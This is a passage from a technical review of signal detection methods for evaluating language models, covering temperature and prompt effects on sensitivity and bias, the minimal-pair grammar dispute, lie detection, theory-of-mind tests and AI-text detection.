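This happens because temperature changes the answers being judged. At 0.1, the model's answers to the 5,000 trivia questions included about 2,960 signal items and 2,040 noise items. At 2.0, they included about 1,680 and 3,320, and many of the answers were new. High temperatures also spread the probabilities out, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate, so the higher AUC does not mean that the model knew more. This is like asking human reviewers to be stricter while also giving them a different set of replies to judge.

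Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the scoring. A human check found that the automatic scorer marked 30.1% of right answers as wrong, often because they were wordy. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because each question produces the same wordy answer every time. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

The experiment also tested whether the evidence curves for right and wrong answers were equally wide, which would give the ROC line on z axes a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On trivia at a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, so the evidence for right answers varied about 1.3 to 1.75 times as much as the evidence for wrong ones. In tests of human memory, the slope is typically about 0.8. The ordinary d′ formula assumes equal widths, so it is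 unreliable for these models.

Even d_a, which allows for unequal spreads, may not be safe for every model. For the Llama base model at a temperature of 1, d_a was 1.45, which under bell curves implies an AUC of .85, close to the measured .84. For Mistral, d_a was 1.97, which implies an AUC of .92, far above the measured .71. Sorting Mistral's answers into bins of equal size lowered its d_a to about 1.5, but that still implies an AUC of roughly .86.

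The three models also answered 2,000 of the trivia questions as a forced choice among four options. Cacioli reports that d′ from this test was on average about 1.9 units higher than d_a from the ratings. The gaps in the paper's overall scores are 1.92, 0.88 and 0.46 for the three models, so they vary widely. Temperature does not account for the gap. Cacioli attributes it to near-perfect scores. The two post-trained models got 97.5% and 94.5% right, and at that level a few errors change d′ a lot.

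The two tests probably also gave different results because their noise items differed. When Cacioli compared the official right answers with the models' own mistakes, d_a was mostly near zero, because a model assigns high probability to its own mistakes. When randomly chosen wrong answers replaced those mistakes, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. The two formats should not be expected to agree when one uses a model's own errors and the other uses options that somebody else picked.

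Open-ended questions are also a problem for related measures. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) dropped an efficiency ratio based on meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness, because open-ended questions don't involve a choice between two answers.

The closest thing to an incentive in these experiments was a pair of prompts in the temperature study, one urging liberal answering and the other urging caution. The prompts did not produce a graded shift in the criterion, c. The cautious prompt moved c by at most 0.11, lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the two post-trained models refuse 8% and 10.6% of the questions. On this evidence, asking a small model to be careful is a poor way to adjust its criterion.

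### Models deciding when to act

A third study, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), separates the two quantities more successfully. It examines when models judge an action to be warranted, starting with a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy on this benchmark (the average of their accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 65% and 64%, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool and Phi-3.5-mini calls it most of the time.

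The usual measure of the criterion, c, would reveal this difference, but its zero point is the midpoint between a benchmark's signal and noise items, so it changes from one benchmark to the next. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote 1,880 questions with a known amount of evidence. One asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice when a room is very dry. A rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal, and the right answer is Yes when the score is above zero. For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of Yes answers at each score. The curve's slope measures discriminability, and the score at which the curve crosses one half measures the criterion.

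They compared this readout with the standard one, and both ranked the models by discriminability in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). The correlation between the criterion rankings was only 0.77, but it rose to 0.99 when the researchers divided c by d′. By their conversion formula, a model with a c of 0.5 crosses one half at a score of about 0.7 if its d′ is 2, and at about 3.1 if its d′ is 0.5. Papers that report "the criterion" may therefore rank the same models differently even if they record the same answers.

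The median share of Yes answers did not rise steadily with the evidence. It was 13% at a score of −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3, so a very helpful tool got hardly more Yes answers than a slightly helpful one. The evidence inside the models may be close to all-or-nothing on such questions, or the researchers' scale may not match it, since only an adverb and the name of the tool convey the amounts. In nine of the 21 models with the most reliable criteria, the share of Yes answers never reached one half, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. The researchers sensibly use only the crossing point's sign and rank.

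Models' discriminability (d′) carried over to other tests, correlating at about 0.7 with their d′ on three of four existing benchmarks. Their criterion (c) was nearly uncorrelated with their c on three of the four, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. A model's c on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its c on another.

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly, by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity that pushed it towards Yes. They kept only the strengths of this pattern at which d′ stayed near its old value, so the stability of d′ in this test is partly a result of that selection. Their follow-up is better evidence. They trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, then tested them on six other benchmarks. In all 23 usable pairings of model and benchmark, c moved towards acting. The AUC, available on five of the benchmarks,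 changed by no more than about 0.01.

In one of these tests, Qwen3-8B judged whether a problem contains enough information to solve. Its criterion c fell by about 2 and its d′ rose by 0.72, while its AUC fell slightly. The model had moved along an unequal-variance ROC curve, but someone with only its yes-or-no answers would have reported a large gain in ability.

### Settings to fix and report

All three studies measure the judgment of a model together with its settings. Today's strongest models are much larger than most of those tested, but a pilot in Laubrock's paper suggests that larger models still have the problem. Four commercial models judged the German chat messages under five prompts, and none labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Confidence ratings from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave an AUC between .69 and .90, depending on the prompt. People in a separate experiment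 reached .82 on the messages, so whether this model did better or worse than people could depend on the prompt.

**Wording.** Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Four mostly answered No to both, so their apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". The flagging team could check for this by asking "Is this harmful?" about some replies and "Is this harmless?" about others, and by giving reviewers both versions too. Worked examples are also part of the wording. In Laubrock's study, adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages, much as practice trials might help people.

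**Answer order.** The base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. Across the models, swapping the order changed the criterion c by 0.78 on average and sensitivity d′ by 0.16. Evaluators can average over both orders, but Laubrock points out that the resulting c is not the criterion of any single prompt. To predict how a model will behave in a product, evaluators need to test it with the order that the product will use.

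Temperature can change a model's measured discriminability (d′) even when the items are fixed. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "harmful" a probability of 70% on every harmful reply and 30% on every harmless one. Its d′ is then 1.05. At temperature 2 its d′ falls to about 0.53, and near zero it always outputs the likelier word and makes no mistakes. The model's underlying scores are the same in all three cases. Evaluators should state the temperature, any other sampling limits, whether they counted sampled answers or read the probabilities directly, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Switching reasoning on made Qwen3.5-27B noticeably readier to act without significantly changing its discriminability, but it improved discriminability in several models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

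A report should give the full prompt, including any stated base rate, and the share of items that received each answer, so that readers can spot a model whose answers hardly varied. If the claim is about one product, the team can test that product's exact settings. To support a claim about the model in general, the team needs to test several prompts and report how much the results vary between them, just as it would need more than one reviewer to support a claim about reviewers in general.

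## Experiments and re-analyses: one item at a time or two side by side

Evaluators also have to choose whether a judge sees items one at a time or in pairs. This choice was central to a dispute over how well language models judge grammar. One group concluded that the models did little better than chance, while another, analyzing the same models on closely related sentences, found them nearly perfect. The models date from 2022 and early 2023, and later ones have outperformed people on the original kind of test, but the disagreement about method applies to any comparison of AI and human judgment.

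### Asking about single sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences. There were ten sentences for each of eight constructions, and half of the 80 were ungrammatical. One construction was centre embedding, which puts one clause inside another. "The cake that the boy who the girl had invited was delicious" is an ungrammatical example, because it is missing the verb for what the boy did to the cake.

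The researchers asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. Eighty native English speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. The models and the people did not differ significantly on grammatical sentences, but the people did much better on ungrammatical ones.

Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers determine its hit rate (the share of grammatical sentences that got a "yes") and its false-alarm rate (the share of ungrammatical sentences that got a "yes").

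| | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

Davinci3 has the lowest accuracy and the highest d′, although 80 sentences are too few to rank models this close together. The models leaned heavily towards "yes", as Dentella and colleagues reported, but all three d′ values are low, so removing that bias would not have made them good judges.

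The people had some help that the models lacked. Each person saw ten sentences of a single construction, repeated ten times in random order, so they could compare good and bad examples of that construction. Their accuracy rose as the sentences were repeated. The models received all eight constructions mixed together.

### Comparing probabilities within pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests both its knowledge of English grammar and its understanding of the term "grammatically correct". Many people speak a language well without being able to talk about its rules.

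Hu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of sentences instead of asking the models questions. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For each original sentence, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Linguists call these two sentences a minimal pair, or matched pair. The model was counted as right if it gave the grammatical version the higher probability. Since the two sentences share nearly all their words, a rare word lowers both probabilities and should not affect which is higher.

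On this test, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% for every construction except centre embedding. People had also struggled with centre embedding, scoring 47.1% in the single-sentence test. Length may partly explain the models' lower scores there. The ungrammatical version is shorter because it lacks a verb, and a shorter sentence tends to have a higher probability because fewer word probabilities are multiplied together.

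Human acceptance of a sentence also rose as its surprisal under the model fell relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. It marked singular "themselves" as wrong, though many English speakers find it normal. Some of the "errors" that people and models made in the original study may be real differences in usage.

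### Task demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, set out the general argument about task demands, which make a test harder but have nothing to do with the ability being tested. For example, putting sums into word problems changes the task demands but not the arithmetic, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Developmental psychologists know this problem well, since infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word.

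Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 open-weight base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on matched pairs of sentences. In one condition, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. In the other, they showed the model both sentences, once in each order, and asked which was more grammatically correct. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy, and the gap was smaller for larger models, though for grammar this trend was only just significant (p = .046). Models from the Pythia and OLMo families were near chance when asked to choose.

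This is better evidence for task demands than the re-analysis of davinci2 and davinci3. Both conditions used pairs, so pairing cannot explain why the models did worse when asked. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested "auxiliary oversight".

### The best possible threshold

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had judged people on single sentences but models on pairs, and argued that both should be judged the same way. They reasoned that if a sentence's probability reflects its grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Using the probabilities Hu and colleagues had published, they searched for the most accurate cut-off. It classified 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2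 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as when Dentella and colleagues had asked the models directly.

These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same sentences they used to score it. A longer paper by the same team, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), repeated the analysis on the probabilities from Hu and Frank's 13 models. Accuracy with the best cut-off was between 55% and 61% on both sets of sentences.

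The two sides' studies varied both in whether researchers asked the model or read its probabilities and in whether they scored sentences alone or in pairs, which makes four possible combinations.

| | Single sentences | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 59% (davinci2), 56% (davinci3) | Near 50% (Pythia and OLMo models) |
| Reading probabilities | 60% (davinci2), 58% (davinci3) | Near 100% on most constructions (davinci2, davinci3) |

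The top right cell uses different models from the other cells, so the table is only suggestive. Still, when sentences were tested one at a time, reading davinci2's probabilities instead of asking it made almost no difference. The high scores came from combining probability readings with matched sentences.

### What matching cancels

Signal detection theory can test whether showing sentences in pairs could have produced these high scores on its own. Assuming equally wide bell curves and a neutral cut-off, an accuracy of 60% implies a d′ of about 0.51. A judge with that d′ should pick the grammatical sentence from 64% of pairs, according to the forced-choice formula. The same calculation predicts 61% for davinci3, which had an accuracy of 58%. Both predictions are far below the near-perfect scores that Hu and colleagues found.

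That formula assumes independent pairs. Sentences in a matched pair share most of their words, so much of the variation in their log-probabilities cancels out, as it does for two replies to the same prompt. If the correlation between the two log-probabilities is ρ, the formula becomes

accuracy on matched pairs = Φ(d′/√[2(1 − ρ)])

With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary formula, and a d′ of 0.51 gives about 64% correct on matched pairs. With ρ = .95, the same d′ gives about 95%. So the same probabilities can produce a near-perfect score on matched pairs and a poor score on single sentences.

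Similarly, the heights of seven-year-olds and eight-year-olds overlap so much that height is a poor guide to which group a child is in, but nearly every child is taller at eight than at seven.

Before this dispute, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) noted in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* that the probabilities of two minimally different sentences can be compared directly, but a single sentence's probability must be adjusted before it can measure acceptability.

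Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, later worked out why. In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, P(m), and on whether the writer makes a grammatical slip, which has a small probability ε. For a matched pair this gives approximately

log P(grammatical version) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical version) = log P(m) + log ε + log A

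where A is roughly constant and reflects how many different slips are possible. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), so only the cost of the slip remains. Without matching, the message can easily outweigh the grammar. Suppose a slip makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and one message is a million times more common than another. The ungrammatical version of the common message is then still 1,000 times more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did something similar with "The moons emerge", which it found less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom write about several moons.

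The 2025 study tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings grew further apart. The researchers then pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairing, and measured how well probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones. The AUC never exceeded .75, even with probabilities adjusted for sentence length or word frequency. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

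An AUC of .75 means 75% accuracy on independent pairs, so matching added at least five points. The gain was much smaller than in the earlier exchange, partly because averaging over the words in a sentence had already removed some irrelevant variation.

This answers one of the critics' arguments. When a cut-off on single-sentence probabilities works poorly, that does not show that the model has failed to learn grammar, because even a model that had learned it perfectly would have to give rare messages low probabilities. The critics also argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one, and that a model should be able to do the same to count as human-like. That argument remains unanswered, because high scores on pairs do not show whether a model can recognize a bad sentence on its own.

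Researchers also dispute whether the models' preference has anything to do with grammar. Leivada and colleagues point out that models may favour well-formed sentences simply because these are more common in their training data. Matching doesn't rule this out. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) studies the question using probes trained to recognize grammatical sentences from a model's internal activity. Giving a probe the sentence's probability as well improved it very little. This could mean that the probe had found something other than probability, or that it was already using probability, since the researchers could recover much of that from the same internal activity.

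### Newer models on single sentences

Later models could answer when asked, which largely settled the factual question. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact prompt people had seen, which said to reply C for correct or N for not correct. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

Leivada and colleagues objected to the scoring. Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct, though it hardly answers the question and merely contains the right letter. When Leivada and colleagues recoded such replies as wrong, people beat davinci2 and davinci3. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that those two models performed near chance. Both sides agreed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, though Leivada and colleagues suggested that the newer models might have been trained on online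 copies of the test sentences.

The critics found a similar result in their own follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024). They tested ChatGPT-4 on 40 of the sentences, covering four constructions, and it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. They emphasized that ChatGPT-4 was better than people only on grammatical sentences and changed its answer more often when they repeated a question (12.5% of the time, against 9.6% for people).

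Only half of the 80 people judged those four constructions, but the human results seem to include all 80, so the two averages being compared may cover different sentences.

ChatGPT-4's weakness on ungrammatical sentences is also partly due to response bias. It accepted 93.5% of grammatical sentences, and its overall accuracy implies that it rejected about 67% of ungrammatical ones. These rates give a d′ (sensitivity) of 1.96 and a c (response bias) of −0.54. With the same d′ and no bias towards "yes", it would have judged about 84% of each kind correctly. Its lower accuracy on ungrammatical sentences is therefore poor evidence that it is insensitive to grammatical errors.

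### Retesting people

Task demands can also make people look worse than they are. In 2016, researchers garbled voice commands so that speech-recognition software still acted on them but people heard only noise. None of the listeners asked to transcribe the commands could do so, and the researchers described the commands as unintelligible to people.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) thought transcription was too harsh a test because a listener who catches part of a message may still score zero. They made 54 garbled clips of familiar phrases and a reversed copy of each, then recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments. Excluding people who failed attention or sound checks left between 56 and 83 in each experiment.

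In the first experiment, listeners heard a clip and its reversed copy and chose the one that contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time. A repeat of the experiment gave 63.8%. In the second experiment, other listeners heard the clips one at a time and said whether each contained speech. They were right on 63.0% of the forward clips and 61.5% of the reversed ones.

The single-clip results give a d′ of about 0.62, which predicts 67% correct on independent pairs. All listeners in the two paired experiments together also averaged 67%. The change in format therefore explains the whole gain, and listeners were no better at telling speech from noise when they heard two clips.

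Matching the two clips in each pair for length, loudness and pitch seems to have added nothing here, probably because listeners were not using those features to decide whether a single clip was speech. A sentence's probability, by contrast, depends heavily on things unrelated to grammar. Evaluators therefore can't assume that matched pairs will raise scores by a fixed amount or help both sides equally.

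The other experiments tested whether people understood the clips.

- Listeners heard a phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose between two endings. They were right 67.6% of the time. This experiment used the 20 phrases that earlier listeners had recognized most accurately as speech, and catching one key word was often enough.
- In a version that showed the endings only after the clip had finished, listeners who played it just once scored 69.8%.
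- Listeners solved sums such as "six minus two", choosing between two answers, and got 64.6% right. Someone who heard only "minus" could guess that the smaller answer was likelier, but listeners did just as well (67.8%) on problems where that kind of guess would be wrong.

These results show that people can understand the commands to some extent, but not that they understand them well. If listeners guessed between the two answers whenever they couldn't work out a sum, 64.6% correct means that they worked out only about 29% of the sums.

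Lepori and Firestone acknowledge that the paired test may have given listeners an unfair advantage, because they could pick the more speech-like clip even if neither sounded like speech. Someone whose phone is under attack hears one clip, with no reversed copy for comparison. The single-clip experiment is closer to that situation, but its listeners still knew that some clips contained hidden speech. A person who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

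### Choosing a format

The two groups of linguists and psychologists disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Leivada and colleagues want humans and AI models to take the same test. Hu and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that a test should suit whoever is taking it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by giving it a Rubik's cube.

Which side is right depends on the claim. If researchers only want to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, they don't need a human score, and it is reasonable to compare the probabilities the model assigns to matched sentences. To say that a model judges grammar as well as people do, they need to give people the same pairs, which nobody in this exchange did. A person with no bias toward either answer who judges 76.1% of single sentences correctly has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.42, and should get about 84% of independent pairs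 right. The score on matched pairs could be higher. The models' near-perfect results should therefore have been compared with a human baseline of at least 84%, rather than 76%.

Testing people on pairs is straightforward. Warstadt and colleagues describe forced choice between minimal pairs as a standard way to check whether published grammar judgments replicate. Leivada and colleagues object to asking which of two sentences is "more" grammatical, since in their view a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. Researchers can avoid this objection by asking which of the two is grammatical.

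Reading a model's probabilities is harder to match with a human test, because people have no equivalent. It is also often impossible with commercial models. Leivada and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had stopped providing probabilities for most of its models. Evaluators who can only ask questions should at least check that the model understands the task, for example with a few very easy items, before treating a low score as a lack of ability.

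The single-item test is the right one for the flagging team because replies arrive one at a time, on every sort of topic, and the model has to apply one standard to all of them. If the team's specialists rewrote each harmful reply so that only the harmful part changed, the model might pick the harmful version from 95% of the pairs but, as the grammar dispute shows, sort only about 60% of single replies correctly. A company that relied on the paired result would badly overestimate how much harm the model would catch.

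The rewritten pairs would still help show why the model fails. If it does well on pairs but badly on single replies, it can detect the harmful content, but something else, such as topic or length, is influencing its judgment more. The team could then try to correct for that. If the model also does badly on pairs, and the team has ruled out a problem with the question, a better cut-off won't help.

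Evaluators may be justified in showing items in pairs when they test for dangerous capabilities, because heavy task demands could hide what a model can do. But if they set the danger threshold from experts' scores, the experts need to take the paired test too. Otherwise, the threshold will be too low for that format.

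## Experiments where humans and models lean towards different answers

Differences in response bias have both created and hidden gaps between people and models in experiments on lie detection, social reasoning and telling human text from AI text.

### Lie detection

Most people tend to believe what others tell them. According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes decades of research in which people called statements true more often than false and were poor at detecting lies. Professionals such as police officers did not do significantly better.

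Researchers call this tendency "truth bias" and usually measure it as the share of all messages that a judge calls true. To convert their results into d′ and c, we can treat lies as the signal. A hit is then a lie that the judge calls a lie, a false alarm is a true message that the judge calls a lie, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to call messages lies.

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had people and early chatbots judge whether nearly 1,000 messages were true. Depending on the prompt, people were right 50% to 53% of the time and called 59% to 64% of the messages true. The models called 67% to 99% true. If half the messages were true, the human figures imply a d′ of at most 0.16 and a c between 0.2 and 0.4, meaning that people could hardly tell lies from truths and leaned mildly towards judging messages true.

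*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the detailed results for one of these models, GPT-3.5. With a neutral prompt, it called 99% of the messages true and was right 51% of the time, about the same as people. When the prompt stated the real share of lies, it called 67% true and was right 61% of the time. Its skill at telling lies from truths rose only slightly (d′ went from 0.50 to 0.64), while its bias towards answering "true" fell sharply (c went from 2.6 to 0.45). GPT-3.5 may therefore have been more skilled than people even with the neutral prompt, but its reluctance to call messages lies hid the difference. The evidence for this is thin, because with the neutral prompt it detected only about 1% of the lies, so that d′ depends on a handful of answers.

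#### A model that accused nearly everyone

Later experiments found the opposite leaning. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Some recordings showed people describing their feelings about friends, truthfully or not, and others showed interviews with people suspected of cheating.

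*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, gives the rates for one of the studies. The model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, and it accused the other 80.5% of honest speakers of lying. These rates give a d′ of 0.21 and a c of −0.97, so the high accuracy on lies is almost entirely due to a bias towards answering "lie". With equal numbers of lies and truths, the model would be right 53% of the time. Quoting only its accuracy on lies would make it seem far better than people at detecting them.

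Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned the other way on the friend recordings, where it called 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of those statements were true, its d′ was 0.46 and its c was 0.59. Its criterion depended on what it was judging, so it can't accurately be called simply "lie-biased" or "truth-biased".

Bias was most damaging on a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. When the sample contained the naturally occurring share of liars, the model's accuracy was 15.9%. Most people in such a sample are honest, so accuracy depends mainly on how many of them the judge believes. If one in ten people lied, for instance, the model believed at most 18% of the honest ones.

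#### Reasoning models

Barkett and colleagues tested whether newer models had the same problem, including reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Eight models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, under three prompts. The main reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true on average, compared with 71% for the models without reasoning.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which models could tell deceptive reviews from truthful ones. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and DeepSeek's V3 54.0%. But GPT-4.1 labelled only 11 reviews deceptive and was right about ten of them, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the 11 were picked at random. V3 labelled 80 deceptive and was wrong about 36. Their d′ values work out at 1.04 for GPT-4.1 and 0.21 for V3.

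OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 67% of the time with the same prompt, 12.5 points more than GPT-4.1. Its d′ was 0.90, so this experiment gives no sign that it was better at telling deceptive reviews from honest ones. It was much more willing to label reviews deceptive, with a c of 0.22 compared with 1.80 for GPT-4.1. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain because it labeled so few reviews deceptive, and unequal spreads may have inflated its d′. Even so, the accuracy figures don't show that reasoning made o3 better at recognizing lies.

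In some models, the prompt changed sensitivity (d′) as well as the criterion. When the prompt openly raised the possibility of deception, o3's d′ rose to 1.32, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.97 to 0.47.

Barkett and colleagues also interpret high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. But any judge that needs strong evidence before calling a statement a lie will show this pattern. To establish sycophancy, researchers would have to show that the model's answers change with what the user seems to want to hear.

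#### Giving models a theory of lying

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve models' lie detection with prompts based on seven theories of deception. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half of the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the research literature. The models made 39,200 judgments of 700 written statements.

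Accuracy was nearly the same with the passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). The choice of theory changed accuracy by eight points, but it changed the share of statements judged true by 56 points, from 32% to 88%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had little evidence, rather than better evidence.

Their detailed results support this even more strongly than the accuracy figures do. Here are the hotel review results for five of the theories, without the extra passages. Each row combines 800 judgments by the four models.

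| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people give details that others could check | 71.9% | 64.8% | 21.0% | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Honest accounts have more details and complications | 70.6% | 70.2% | 29.0% | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Liars leak their emotions | 63.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Liars adapt to the other person in a conversation | 57.4% | 15.8% | 1.0% | 1.32 | 1.67 |
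| People are honest by default | 51.6% | 3.5% | 0.25% | 1.00 | 2.31 |

Accuracy falls by 20 points from the first row to the last, but d′ hardly changes. The d′ in the last row is a rough estimate because it depends on 15 accusations, and combining four models with different criteria makes all the values approximate. They still show how a model could score 52%, like the people in the earlier experiment, while being much better at telling lies from truths.

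Bias had the opposite effect on a set of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Of the 112 students, 94 were honest, so believing everyone would have given an accuracy of 84%. Accuracy was 73.7% with the truth-default prompt and 32.4% with the prompt about liars adapting to a conversation, but the d′ values were 0.05 and −0.16, so neither prompt enabled the models to tell liars from honest students. The truth-default prompt was more accurate because it led the models to believe most students, and most students were honest.

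The overall results have the same weakness. About 59% of the judgments were about truthful statements, so calling every statement truthful would have beaten all seven theories.

### Social reasoning

Lie detection researchers tested both lies and truths, but some psychological tests use only one kind of item, so they cannot distinguish a biased judge from a good one.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues ran into this problem in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). They compared 1,907 people with the now-old models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of irony, hints, false beliefs and complex social stories, and did clearly worse only on the test about faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, beat people on that test and scored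 100% in all but one of its 15 runs.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill buys new curtains. Her friend Lisa sees them in Jill's bedroom, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to the equivalent question is "no" in every story.

GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually said that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 answers from the GPT models said that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three possible explanations:

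- GPT-4 could not work out what the speaker knew.
- It could think of the right explanation but did not find it likelier than the alternatives.
- It found the right explanation likeliest but would not commit to it without more evidence.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation, that it had been using a very strict criterion for giving a definite answer.

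This result could still be due to bias. The right answer to the new question was always "didn't know", so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. A referee had raised a similar objection, recorded in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee asked GPT-4 fifteen times whether somebody in "the story" had said something they shouldn't have, without giving it any story, and it nearly always said yes.

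#### The follow-up with three versions of each story

In reply, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In the first, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact; in the second, that the speaker did; and in the third, neutral version, neither. A judge who understands the stories should answer "didn't know" more often for the first version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often for the second. A judge with only a bias will give the same answers to all three.

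Nine hundred new participants each answered one item, and each model answered 270 times. The answers of people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all changed in both of the expected directions. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, so the stories had some effect on its answers. But its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge. Strachan and colleagues call its superiority on the original test illusory, which is reasonable, although their statistics only slightly favour "no difference" between those two versions.

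The follow-up also asked whether anybody in the story had said something they should not have. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas version | Neutral version | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across the three versions, GPT-4 looks slightly better than people, GPT-3.5 mostly answers yes, and LLaMA2-70B's answers give no information. The faux pas version alone would have made all three models look 16 points better than people.

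People never took the first reworded test, so GPT-4's perfect score on it has no human baseline. People did take the later test, and GPT-4 expressed uncertainty more often than they did in the neutral version, where the story gives no reason to prefer either answer. It did so in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

GPT-4's original answers may not have been mistakes. Another referee agreed with GPT-4 that one of the published stories, about an uncle and an apple pie, did not make clear what the speaker knew. About 78% of people gave the expected answer to that story. The scoring rule counted "unclear" as wrong, so it used people's willingness to guess as the standard for a correct answer.

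### Telling human text from AI text

Researchers often ask people to identify AI-written text, but seldom give AI models the same task under the same conditions. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Beyond pass or fail*, with 3,824 people and two generations of OpenAI models.

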